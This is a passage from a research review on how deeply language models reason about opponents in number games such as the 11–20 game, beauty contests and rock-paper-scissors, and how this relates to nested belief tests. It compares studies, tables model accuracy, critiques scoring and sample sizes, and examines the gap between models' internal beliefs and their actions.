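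- In the modified 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. The levels run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids even if they lose. A tie gives each player 6 before they pay. The levels run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
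- In Nash Demand, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the lower demand earns 80 percent of its amount and the higher one earns nothing. The levels run from 20 down to 11, and then to 9.

In these three games, a model could reach the right number by repeating a constant step. Only the ring game rules that out.

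### When the model knows the opponent's level

Four models played all four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. Each model faced each opponent 20 times per game. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first with the level stated and then with only the past moves.

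| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash Demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the level was stated, three of the models were right most of the time in every game, at depths far beyond the two or three steps people usually take. They scored between 71 and 87 percent in the ring game, which is good evidence that they were working through the steps rather than just extending a pattern.

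Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored much lower, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91 percent of the time in every game. Beyond depth 4 it consistently stopped one step short. For example, a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 60, so the correct reply is 58. Stopping one step short means predicting that the opponent will ask for 62 and answering 60.

To find out where such errors came from, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the numbers from each chain of thought without seeing the final answer. They then checked every step. Sonnet worked out each best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps. For all four models, the final choice nearly always fitted the stated belief about the opponent. That agreement is probably somewhat overstated, because the comparison leaves out trials whose reasoning was too confused to yield a clear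 belief.

Sonnet's errors may be due to a change in the prompts rather than the extra depth. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker". From level 4 upwards, it gave a level number and a definition, and Sonnet began to fall short at the same point. Gemma's accuracy fell only at depths 9 and 10.

The prompts for higher levels also supplied most of the method. They described what level 0 does and how each higher level best-responds to the one below. A model then had to repeat this procedure the right number of times. This is a real ability, but a model could have it without being able to follow nested beliefs in a story, as with the subtractions in the original 11–20 game.

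### When the model sees only past moves

When the models had only past moves to go on, their accuracy fell sharply in the all-pay auction and Nash Demand. In the ring game it fell for three of the four models, and in the modified 11–20 game it held up. Sonnet improved in two games. One reason may be that past moves show what an opponent tends to choose, so the model needs to find only one best response and doesn't have to keep count of a long chain of reasoning steps.

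Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models find it much harder to infer an opponent's depth than to use a stated one. But their scoring may exaggerate the difficulty, because the past moves contained deliberate noise. They drew each move *s* with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × *u*(*s*)),

where *u*(*s*) is the move's payoff against the level below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a larger λ means less noise. The scores above are for λ = 10, the least noisy of three settings. Even so, in Nash Demand a level-1 opponent makes its best response, 19, only about 41 percent of the time. It demands 18 about 24 percent of the time and 17 about 14 percent.

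The experiment accepts only 18 as correct, since 18 is the best response to 19. But a demand of 18 earns almost nothing unless the opponent demands 19, so it averages about 5.9 against these moves, while a demand of 15 averages about 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the whole record would therefore be marked wrong by several levels.

The same calculation fits the results in the other games. In the all-pay auction, the best reply to a level-1 opponent's noisy record is 3, one more than the accepted answer of 2. The models were within one level of the accepted answer in 78 to 90 percent of trials but matched it exactly in only 10 to 18 percent. In the modified 11–20 game, the large bonus keeps the noise small, so a level-1 opponent makes its best response about 96 percent of the time. The models did well in this game except at the two ends of the range. At depth 10, they chose 70 in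 64 of 80 trials when the accepted answer was 50. Against the opponent's record, choosing 70 yields 70 and choosing 50 yields about 68.

The very low scores are therefore weak evidence that models misjudge their opponents. A fairer test would compare what each choice earned on average with the most any choice could have earned.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for explicit mentalizing in this condition, meaning that the chain of thought describes the opponent as reasoning about the model's choice. They did not tell the model in the prompt that the opponent did this.

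| Model | Accuracy without explicit mentalizing | Accuracy with it | Share of trials with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |

Every model was more accurate in the trials where it mentalized. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the models to mentalize in particular trials. Mentalizing may be more common in the games, depths or noise settings that are easier to score well on. It may also lead models towards the accepted answers, which assume an opponent who reasons exactly and makes no mistakes.

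The comparison between models does not suggest that mentalizing improves accuracy. Sonnet mentalized least but had the highest overall accuracy, about 21 percent, while the other three models were at 17 or 18 percent.

### Do models change depth during a game?

A good player should adjust as the opponents' behaviour becomes clear. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, and found no such adjustment. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

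In a one-shot beauty contest, each model size repeatedly chose one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses varied widely. Larger models generally guessed lower, with two exceptions. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when heavily compressed and about 44.5 when less compressed, so its apparent depth of reasoning depended on the compression. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100, so its estimated depth of reasoning depends on which starting point is assumed.

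The evidence about adjustment comes from a different game, Teo's public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains from contributions but the contributor loses. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give 0.91 fewer per round on average. Models of every size slightly increased their contributions over the rounds. Even when told that it was the last round, the largest model nearly always gave its usual amount.

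Yet the largest model responded to others when Teo told it what they would contribute on average. For each extra token from the others, it gave about half a token more, much as people do. It could adjust its contribution to a stated expectation but did not seem to revise its expectations during play. Contributions also reflect fairness and a willingness to cooperate, so they are an imperfect measure of reasoning depth. Results from one older model family may also not apply to stronger models.

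Kader and Lee had groups of identical models play the two-thirds game for ten rounds and showed them each round's average. The models' guesses fell over the rounds. All but Gemini 1.5 Flash got close to 0, and the reasoning models got there faster. But lower guesses don't necessarily mean more steps of reasoning. Nagel's players lowered their guesses without reasoning more steps, and a model could also just continue the downward trend.

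Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate the two explanations with GPT-5. In their game, 50 copies of the model decided whether to join a project that was worth more to each member as more joined. The cost of joining changed every round. At equilibrium, only the current cost matters, so the order of costs should make no difference.

When joining had a small effect on others, the order of the costs made a large difference to copies of GPT-5 that saw three past rounds. They missed the equilibrium by only 0.8 participants when costs rose steadily, but by 7.3 when the same costs jumped up and down in ever smaller swings, about as much as copies that saw no history. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 was mostly extrapolating, but their results are more mixed, because the error was only 3.3 with ever larger swings. Past behaviour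 is also useful to a good reasoner whenever the other players are not at equilibrium.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can adjust how many steps it reasons. GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model and 184 people played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs, which reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose as the programs reasoned further ahead. People's scores fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell steeply.

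A statistical model of the choices suggests that GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent, whichever program it faced. People did this clearly only against the simplest program. This interpretation is less certain than the scores, because the analysis dropped the 45 percent of rounds in which no belief about the opponent stood out, and because players who matched the opponent's level more often did not score significantly better. GPT-5 may also have won partly by spotting patterns, since programs that follow fixed rules are predictable.

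### Choosing the right depth

Naming a different opponent can change a model's guess. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models the two-thirds game and told them they were playing against humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". The three versions of the prompt were otherwise identical, and each model answered each version 50 times.

In 21 of the 28 models, guesses were clearly lower against AI opponents. Among those 21, the typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. These five models show the range of behaviour:

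| Median guess | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' abilities were the same in all three versions, so GPT-5's guess of 20 against humans can't reflect the limit of what it could work out. Likewise, participants in the human experiments changed their choices when the experimenter changed their expectations.

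Kim interprets the differences as a sign of self-awareness, partly because guesses were lowest against "AI models like you". Those guesses were only 1.15 points lower on average than guesses against the other kind of AI opponent, and most of the 21 models had the same median for both. A model could produce the whole pattern without any representation of itself, by associating humans with the guesses people usually make and AI with perfect rationality.

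GPT-4.1 nano would rank first on depth alone, since its typical guess was the equilibrium in all three versions. But GPT-5's guess of 21.8 would have come much closer to the first-round target among Nagel's players, which was about 25. Even against other AI models, 0 was not the best choice. If all 28 of Kim's models had played each other, their guesses against AI opponents would have averaged 8.6 and the target would have been about 5.8, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's guess of 5 would have beaten GPT-5's guess of 0.

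Reasoning to a great depth and choosing the right depth are therefore different abilities. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) write that theory of mind in general also requires first deciding how deeply to model the other person, and then reasoning correctly at that depth. They argue that tests for language models mostly cover the second step, because the question reveals the required depth. When they asked GPT-4o which order of belief a question required, it was almost always right.

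A question like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" specifies how many people's beliefs the model must consider. In a number game, the model usually has to work out for itself how many steps to reason. It could therefore answer every question about nested beliefs correctly and still lose the game by reasoning further than its opponents do.

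## Do models with better belief scores reason deeper in games?

Nobody knows yet. No study appears to have given the same language models both a graded test of nested beliefs and a game that measures how many steps they reason. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it doesn't distinguish belief reasoning from general ability.

### Belief scores and levels in people

In children, theory of mind and strategic depth do seem to be related. *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (Fé, Gill and Prowse, 2022) found that theory-of-mind ability and general cognitive ability both predicted children's level-*k* behaviour. The study included more than seven hundred children, according to the working-paper version. Theory of mind also predicted whether a child responded to other players' intentions, but cognitive ability did not.

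*On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) gives less reason to expect a stable link. The study found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two families of games. Direct tests of strategic reasoning also generally failed to predict those levels.

The two results are compatible, because a skill can help in a particular game even if people don't reason at the same level in every game. Children may also differ from each other more than adults do because their skills are still developing, which would make a link easier to detect.

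Language models' levels also vary between games. Kader and Lee's estimates for o1-preview ranged from about one step to about seven, depending on the game. A correlation between belief scores and levels in one game might therefore disappear in another.

### Two models that took both kinds of test

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B have been tested on both belief reasoning and strategic depth, in separate studies. You et al. gave them the HopToM belief questions, and Zhang and Sarkar had them play the ring game, in which each level of reasoning up to nine has its own number.

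DeepSeek got only 14.5 percent of HopToM's certified fourth-order questions right, yet it made exactly the right choice in 86.7 percent of ring games when the prompt stated the opponent's level. Some of those games required nine steps of reasoning.

Prompting may explain much of this gap. In the ring game, DeepSeek had its reasoning mode on, and the prompt explained how each level responds to the one below. On HopToM, it had to answer immediately and got no such instructions. When You and colleagues prompted it to write out its reasoning, it scored 23 percent at fourth order on the prose stories. With extended thinking, the four models they tested, including DeepSeek, averaged 60.5 percent.

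Comparing the two models doesn't answer the question either. The table shows the percentage each model got right, combining certified questions and controls for HopToM.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| HopToM, answers in the model's own words | 36 | 33 |
| HopToM, seven options to choose from | 30 | 45 |
| Ring game, opponent's level stated | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Ring game, only past moves shown | 55.0 | 65.6 |

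DeepSeek leads in the first and third rows, and Gemma leads in the second and fourth. Comparing the first row with the third suggests that the better belief reasoner plays at a greater depth, but comparing the first with the fourth suggests the opposite. Even a consistent lead would be weak evidence of a relationship, because the comparison includes only two models.

### Repeating a rule or searching a story

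DeepSeek's results may also differ because the two tasks require different kinds of work. In the ring game, as in the original 11–20 game, a model needs to remember only the last number and count the steps.

By contrast, a belief question of full effective order requires a model to search the story again for each name in the question. In the story in which Dan, Carol and Ben leave the kitchen one by one, a model that knows Amy thinks the cake is in the oven can't tell from that where she thinks Ben thinks it is.

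HopTrace, a tool built by You and colleagues, uses this repeated searching to answer nested belief questions. A language model first turns the story into a list of events, noting who saw each one and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then searches the whole list again for every layer of the question. To measure how much the repeated searching matters, the researchers replaced it with a procedure that steps backwards from one character's own belief to the next, and average accuracy fell by 39.9 percentage points. Unlike the ring game, these stories require more than passing a single result from step to step.

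DeepSeek had more trouble searching the list than writing it. HopTrace answered about 73 percent of the prose questions correctly when DeepSeek wrote the list and a program searched it. When the models had to apply the search rules themselves, DeepSeek's score dropped to 29 percent, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as they had with the program. These runs did not use extended thinking, so DeepSeek might search better with the reasoning mode it had in the ring game.

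### Belief tests alongside other games

Other studies tested models on both beliefs and games, but their belief tests were shallower or their games don't measure levels of reasoning. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on cognitive tests, standard question-and-answer benchmarks and dialogue games. Theory-of-mind scores correlated better with game scores than with benchmark scores.

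This is weak evidence that nested belief reasoning helps models play. The theory-of-mind test, SimpleToM, has no higher-order questions, and none of the games has a distinct choice for each level of reasoning. The games include Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it, and Wordle, whose standard version has no opponent. Momentè and colleagues single out working memory and emotional intelligence, but not theory of mind, as abilities that correlated significantly with games alone. They call this part of their analysis speculative.

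#### A game with belief questions built in

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) combines belief questions and play in one game. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice draws a three-digit code, say 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, separately guess the code, and then all three see it.

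Eve does not know the secret words, but past hints gradually reveal them. If the hints for digit 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can recognise another hint about storms without knowing that the word is *thunder*. Eve wins if she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong, and Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't. Lupu and colleagues show mathematically that Bob does best by considering what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, which is a second-order belief.

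The researchers added belief questions for the models playing Eve and Alice. Eve's questions adapt a test in which a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils inside and then has to say what they had expected to find. The model playing Eve first guesses the four secret words. In separate prompts, the researchers then reveal the words and ask what it had thought the words were, or what a second eavesdropper would have thought. The model passes the weak version if it doesn't answer with the real words, and the strong version if it gives its own original guess. The model playing Alice has to predict Eve's guess.

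State-of-the-art reasoning models did significantly worse on these questions than older models. Yet Lupu and colleagues also report that success in the game depends mostly on a model's general capabilities. If the newer models are also the stronger players, higher belief scores went with weaker play.

The belief questions are a doubtful measure, though. None goes beyond first order, so they don't test the second-order reasoning that helps in the game. The strong version also requires a model to reproduce a guess it made in a separate prompt. Lupu and colleagues minimized randomness only for the models that allow this setting. Other models may guess differently each time and fail the strong version without misunderstanding anyone's beliefs, although this would not explain a failure on the weak version.

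Success in the game is also an imperfect measure of belief reasoning. Simple programs that choose hints by word similarity did better than the language models, even though they don't represent what anyone believes. Two copies of the same program work well together because they associate words in the same way. When Lupu and colleagues paired programs with different word associations and let them choose from a wide range of hints, most games ended because Bob misunderstood.

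#### Predictions in a beauty contest

A short paper by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), comes closest to combining stated beliefs with a level-*k* game. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, played a beauty contest against each other for five rounds. Guesses ran from 0 to 200, and the target was half the average. Before each guess, every model predicted the round's average and each player's guess.

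| Round | True average | 1.5B predicted | 3B predicted | 7B predicted | 14B predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Average error | – | 31.0 | 14.3 | 22.3 | 19.3 |

Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models tracked the average more accurately, but the bottom row, calculated from their figures, does not support this. The 3B model was the most accurate. The 1.5B model's last two predictions each repeat the true average of the previous round. A player who did the same from the second round onwards would have had a mean error of 21.7, slightly less than the 14B model's 22.6 over the same rounds, so a fairly good prediction in this game doesn't require any thought about the other players.

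Models that made more accurate predictions did not clearly play better either. In another version of the experiment, four copies of the same model played each other. The 7B and 14B models started with lower guesses and reduced them over the rounds, while the 1.5B and 3B models hardly changed theirs. The model with the best predictions was therefore one of the weaker players, although the two results come from different versions of the game.

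The figures in the table appear to come from a single game, so the models could easily rank differently in another. The predictions are also first-order beliefs about the group, which a model can form without working out what anyone thinks about anyone else.

### Too few models

Even with ideal tests, a study of eight models could reliably detect only a very strong link. With eight models, a Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, compared with 0.44 for 20 models and 0.27 for 54. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would find a significant result less than a quarter of the time.

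Momentè and colleagues used a different measure, Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. Eight models form 28 pairs, and if there are no ties, the two tests must rank at least 23 of them in the same order for the result to be significant.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but the eight models come from only four families, and models in the same family usually share training data and methods. Three Qwen models that do well on both tests therefore provide less evidence than three unrelated models would.

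### General ability can produce the correlation

A significant correlation would still be hard to interpret. More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so belief scores and levels of reasoning could rise together even if neither skill contributed to the other.

Partial correlation is one way to estimate what remains once researchers allow for ability. Let *r* be the correlation between belief scores and levels, and let *a* and *b* be the correlations of each with general ability. The partial correlation is

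(*r* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²)).

Suppose *r* is 0.7, which looks like a strong link, and both measures correlate 0.8 with ability. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. A study would need nearly 140 models for a partial correlation that small to be significant.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the best available guide to how much ability would matter in practice. It tested 54 open models on 13 psychological tasks, which included belief questions at seven levels of nesting but no strategic game. A single common score accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the models' results. That score correlated 0.80 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters.

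Individual tasks correlated less strongly with the common score. If that score accounts for 39 percent of the variation, a typical task correlates with it at about 0.63, the square root of 0.39. If both measures correlated with it at that level, a correlation of 0.7 between them would fall to about 0.5 instead of 0.17. The 0.8 example may therefore be too pessimistic, although nested belief questions and level-*k* games could depend on general ability more than the average task does.

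Controlling for general ability can also hide part of belief reasoning's real effect on strategic depth, because belief reasoning may be one of the things that make a model capable. Neither the raw nor the partial correlation measures how much strategic depth would change if only a model's belief reasoning improved.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether tasks of the same kind predict each other better than the common score alone does. They grouped the tasks by kind, with the two belief tasks in one group and memory tasks in others. Using these groups reduced prediction errors by only 3 percent, which could be due to chance, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. If tasks that psychologists group together add so little to predictions of each other, a belief test may not add much to predictions about a game.

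The nested questions also need a control for general difficulty. The 54 models' accuracy fell less with each added level than people's did. Hou and colleagues do not interpret this as better recursive reasoning, because the study also included ordinary questions of matching levels, and the gap between the two kinds of question changed direction from level to level.

### Making a model take more steps

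An experiment can avoid the ability problem by changing how the same model reasons. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) did this by calling the model several times before each decision. At *K* = 1, the model chooses based on the state of the game and its own past moves. At *K* = 2, it first predicts each opponent's choice from that opponent's past moves, using a separate call for each, and then makes its own choice. At *K* = 3, it uses the *K* = 2 procedure to predict each opponent's choice before making its own. With four opponents, one decision takes five calls at *K* = 2 and 21 at *K* = 3.

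Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three games, mostly with GPT-4 and at *K* = 2:

- In a ten-round beauty contest, the target was 0.8 of the average guess.
- In a survival auction, players bid for water over ten days and lost health on days when they failed to win any.
- In a negotiation, two players divided up peppers, cherries and strawberries, each knowing only what the items were worth to them.

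In every game, the model prompted with this method played against copies prompted the same way and copies prompted in six other ways. The table compares the method's average results with those of the best alternative.

| Game | K-Level Reasoning | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest, rounds won | 65% | 42% |
| Survival auction, rounds survived out of 10 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Negotiation, games won | 59% | 54% |

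(The 42 percent is for chain-of-thought prompting. The paper prints an average of 32 percent for this method, but the individual results it lists average 42.)

In the fourth test, SOTOPIA, models role-play social situations and GPT-4 scores their performance. The method helped GPT-4o only a little. Its score for maintaining the relationship, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 2.38 under plain prompting to 2.67, but its score for financial benefit fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Llama 3.1 70B improved on both, with its relationship score rising from 1.38 to 2.40 and its financial score from 0.38 to 0.75.

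Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to higher-order beliefs, but in the main comparisons the model only predicts what its opponents will do and responds. One rival method also asked the model to predict the opponents' actions before choosing, and it won only 40 percent of rounds in the beauty contest. In the auction, it survived 6.2 rounds, fewer than the 6.5 with plain prompting. Both methods take one step of prediction, so greater depth cannot explain the difference. The separate calls, each focused on one opponent's record, are a more likely reason.

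The researchers also estimated GPT-4's depth of reasoning by comparing its guesses with those of human players. The estimate rose from 0.25 to 1.89 at *K* = 3, close to the 1.91 of people who had played the game through a financial newspaper. But *K* = 1 involves no prediction of other players, so *K* = 3 corresponds to two steps as economists usually count them. So the model carried out the two steps that the method required, but this doesn't show that a model with better belief reasoning would take them unprompted.

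### Better play without better predictions

Sohail and colleagues used a simpler intervention, asking models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own. They tested it in the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that predicted how the employee would react to its moves.

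| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

All three models earned much more when they first predicted the employer's moves, and GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people, who averaged about 27. But only GPT-4.1's predictions were more accurate than a coin toss, and Gemini's were less accurate.

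A likely explanation is that the prompt made the models less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5 percent, so the employer could profit by inspecting. When they predicted first, they worked in 40 and 47 percent of rounds. Across eight groups (seven combinations of model and prompt, plus the humans), those that switched choices more often also earned more, with a correlation of 0.735. With so few groups, this is barely significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.95.

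The benefit also depended on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, predicting first did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall score, but its results fell less steeply as its opponents reasoned further ahead. Predicting first can improve a model's play even when the predictions are wrong, so a higher payoff is not evidence that the model understands its opponent better.

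## Why do models fail to act on beliefs they can report?

A model can correctly predict an opponent's move and still choose a losing reply. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock every round, a model may predict "rock" and then fail to play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to choose actions that fit the prediction functional theory of mind. Researchers who test people rarely separate the two, since a person who expects rock will almost certainly play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, so a good score on belief questions may be a poor guide to how a model will play. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this difference between predicting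 and acting to the "knowing-doing gap".

### Rock every time

In the first experiment, several open models each played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. A win added 1 point, a loss subtracted 1, and a tie scored 0. Riemer and colleagues measured how many fewer points per round each model earned than a perfect player would. Random play falls short by 1 point per round, because it averages 0 and the winning move earns 1.

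| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had best-responded to its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B chose its moves in rock-paper-scissors almost at random, even though it predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly. An even mix of the three moves is the game's Nash equilibrium and is safe against an opponent who might do anything. But if an opponent who has played rock 50 times in a row keeps playing it, an even mix wins only about a third of the rounds, while paper would win them all.

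The predictions may not require much understanding, though, because a language model learns to continue text, and "rock" is the obvious continuation of a long list of rocks. When Riemer and colleagues rephrased the prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 percent. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, no better than guessing, and it lost 0.65 points per round, less than the 1.00 it would have lost by following its own predictions. The size and even the direction of the gap between a model's predictions and its play therefore depend on how the experimenter asks for the belief.

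Other versions of the experiment gave the model its opponent's predicted or actual next move before it chose its own. Mixtral received its own prediction, which was correct 92 percent of the time, and still lost 0.64 points per round, when best-responding would have lost 0.12. Llama 3 70B, a stronger model, received the opponent's actual next move and lost 0.24, three times as much as the simple learning program, which started out knowing neither the payoffs nor the opponent. In these cases the model fails after it has the belief, when it has to work out which move beats the opponent's and then choose it.

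A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. Against opponents with a fixed move, it lost only 0.07 points per round, slightly less than the learning program. But it predicted their moves correctly only 63.7 percent of the time, and would have lost 0.54 points per round if it had acted on those predictions. It was less reliable against opponents that reacted to its moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one of these, it predicted 88.9 percent of moves correctly but lost 4.8 points per round, about five times what it would have lost by acting on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other.

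### Reading a belief just before the move

A model's prediction in a separate prompt may differ from whatever guided its move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to read the belief from inside the model as it chose its move.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train the weights to predict a fact that they know but that isn't in the prompt, such as how often the opponent plays a certain action, and then test the probe on new games. Sobotka and colleagues applied the probe to the hidden state at the last word of the prompt, just before the model answered, and called its output the model's internal belief. They compared this with the model's verbal report, its answer when asked directly about the same fact.

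They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, with prompts that asked for an answer and nothing else, in three kinds of game:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt states the payoffs, and the model has to infer how often its opponent plays A.
- In a simplified poker game, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds. The model has to infer an opponent's card.
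- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word. The model has to infer that player's identity or, if it is that player, the word.

The matrix games added a fifth fact to infer, the equilibrium. The probes were more accurate than the verbal reports on every fact except the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the hidden state. A model can therefore answer a belief question wrongly even when it has information about the answer. However, the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the models had no such training.

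A probe might also do the inference itself, using moves that the hidden state only records. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of each game. The predictor stayed near chance on the equilibrium, where the probe did well, so the model must have done some of the inference. The predictor came close to the probe on how often the opponent played A, but that belief is little more than a tally of past moves.

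#### Longer chains and longer games

Probe accuracy fell when the models had to combine several inferences. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to infer which one it faced. In the easiest condition, one type played A 28 percent of the time and the other 63 percent. In the second, each type had separate frequencies for red and blue rounds. In the hardest, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play before comparing that with the record. The probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75 percent of the time in the easiest condition and less than 65 percent in the second. Some were close to chance in the hardest. The decline does not show how many levels of nested belief a model can handle, because the task requires a chain of different calculations rather than beliefs about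 beliefs.

The larger models nevertheless chose best responses most often in the hardest condition, 94 percent of the time for Llama. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the payoffs and past moves without identifying the type. The figure is also hard to interpret because, when an opponent plays a mixed equilibrium of such a game, A and B earn the player the same amount on average, so either choice is a best response.

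The models also reacted less and less to new evidence. Bayes' rule fixes how far each move should shift a belief about the opponent's type. If *b*ₜ(1) and *b*ₜ(2) are the probabilities of the two types after round *t*, and type *z* plays the observed move *a* with probability π_*z*(*a*), then

log(*b*ₜ(1)/*b*ₜ(2)) − log(*b*ₜ₋₁(1)/*b*ₜ₋₁(2)) = log(π₁(*a*)/π₂(*a*)).

With the frequencies above, seeing the opponent play A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44. Early in the matrix games, Llama's internal beliefs shifted by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct shifts had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn. The decline came more from shifts that were too small than from shifts in the wrong direction, and verbal reports also got worse.

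### What the unused information was worth

The belief-action gap is the payoff a player loses by not best-responding to its own belief. For a belief *b* and a chosen action *a*, it is

max over *a*′ of E_*b*[*u*(*a*′)] − E_*b*[*u*(*a*)],

where E_*b*[*u*(*a*)] is the average payoff of *a* if the belief is right. Suppose A pays 8 points when the opponent plays A and 2 when the opponent plays B, while B always pays 5. A player who believes the opponent will play A 70 percent of the time should value A at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. Choosing B leaves a gap of 1.2 points.

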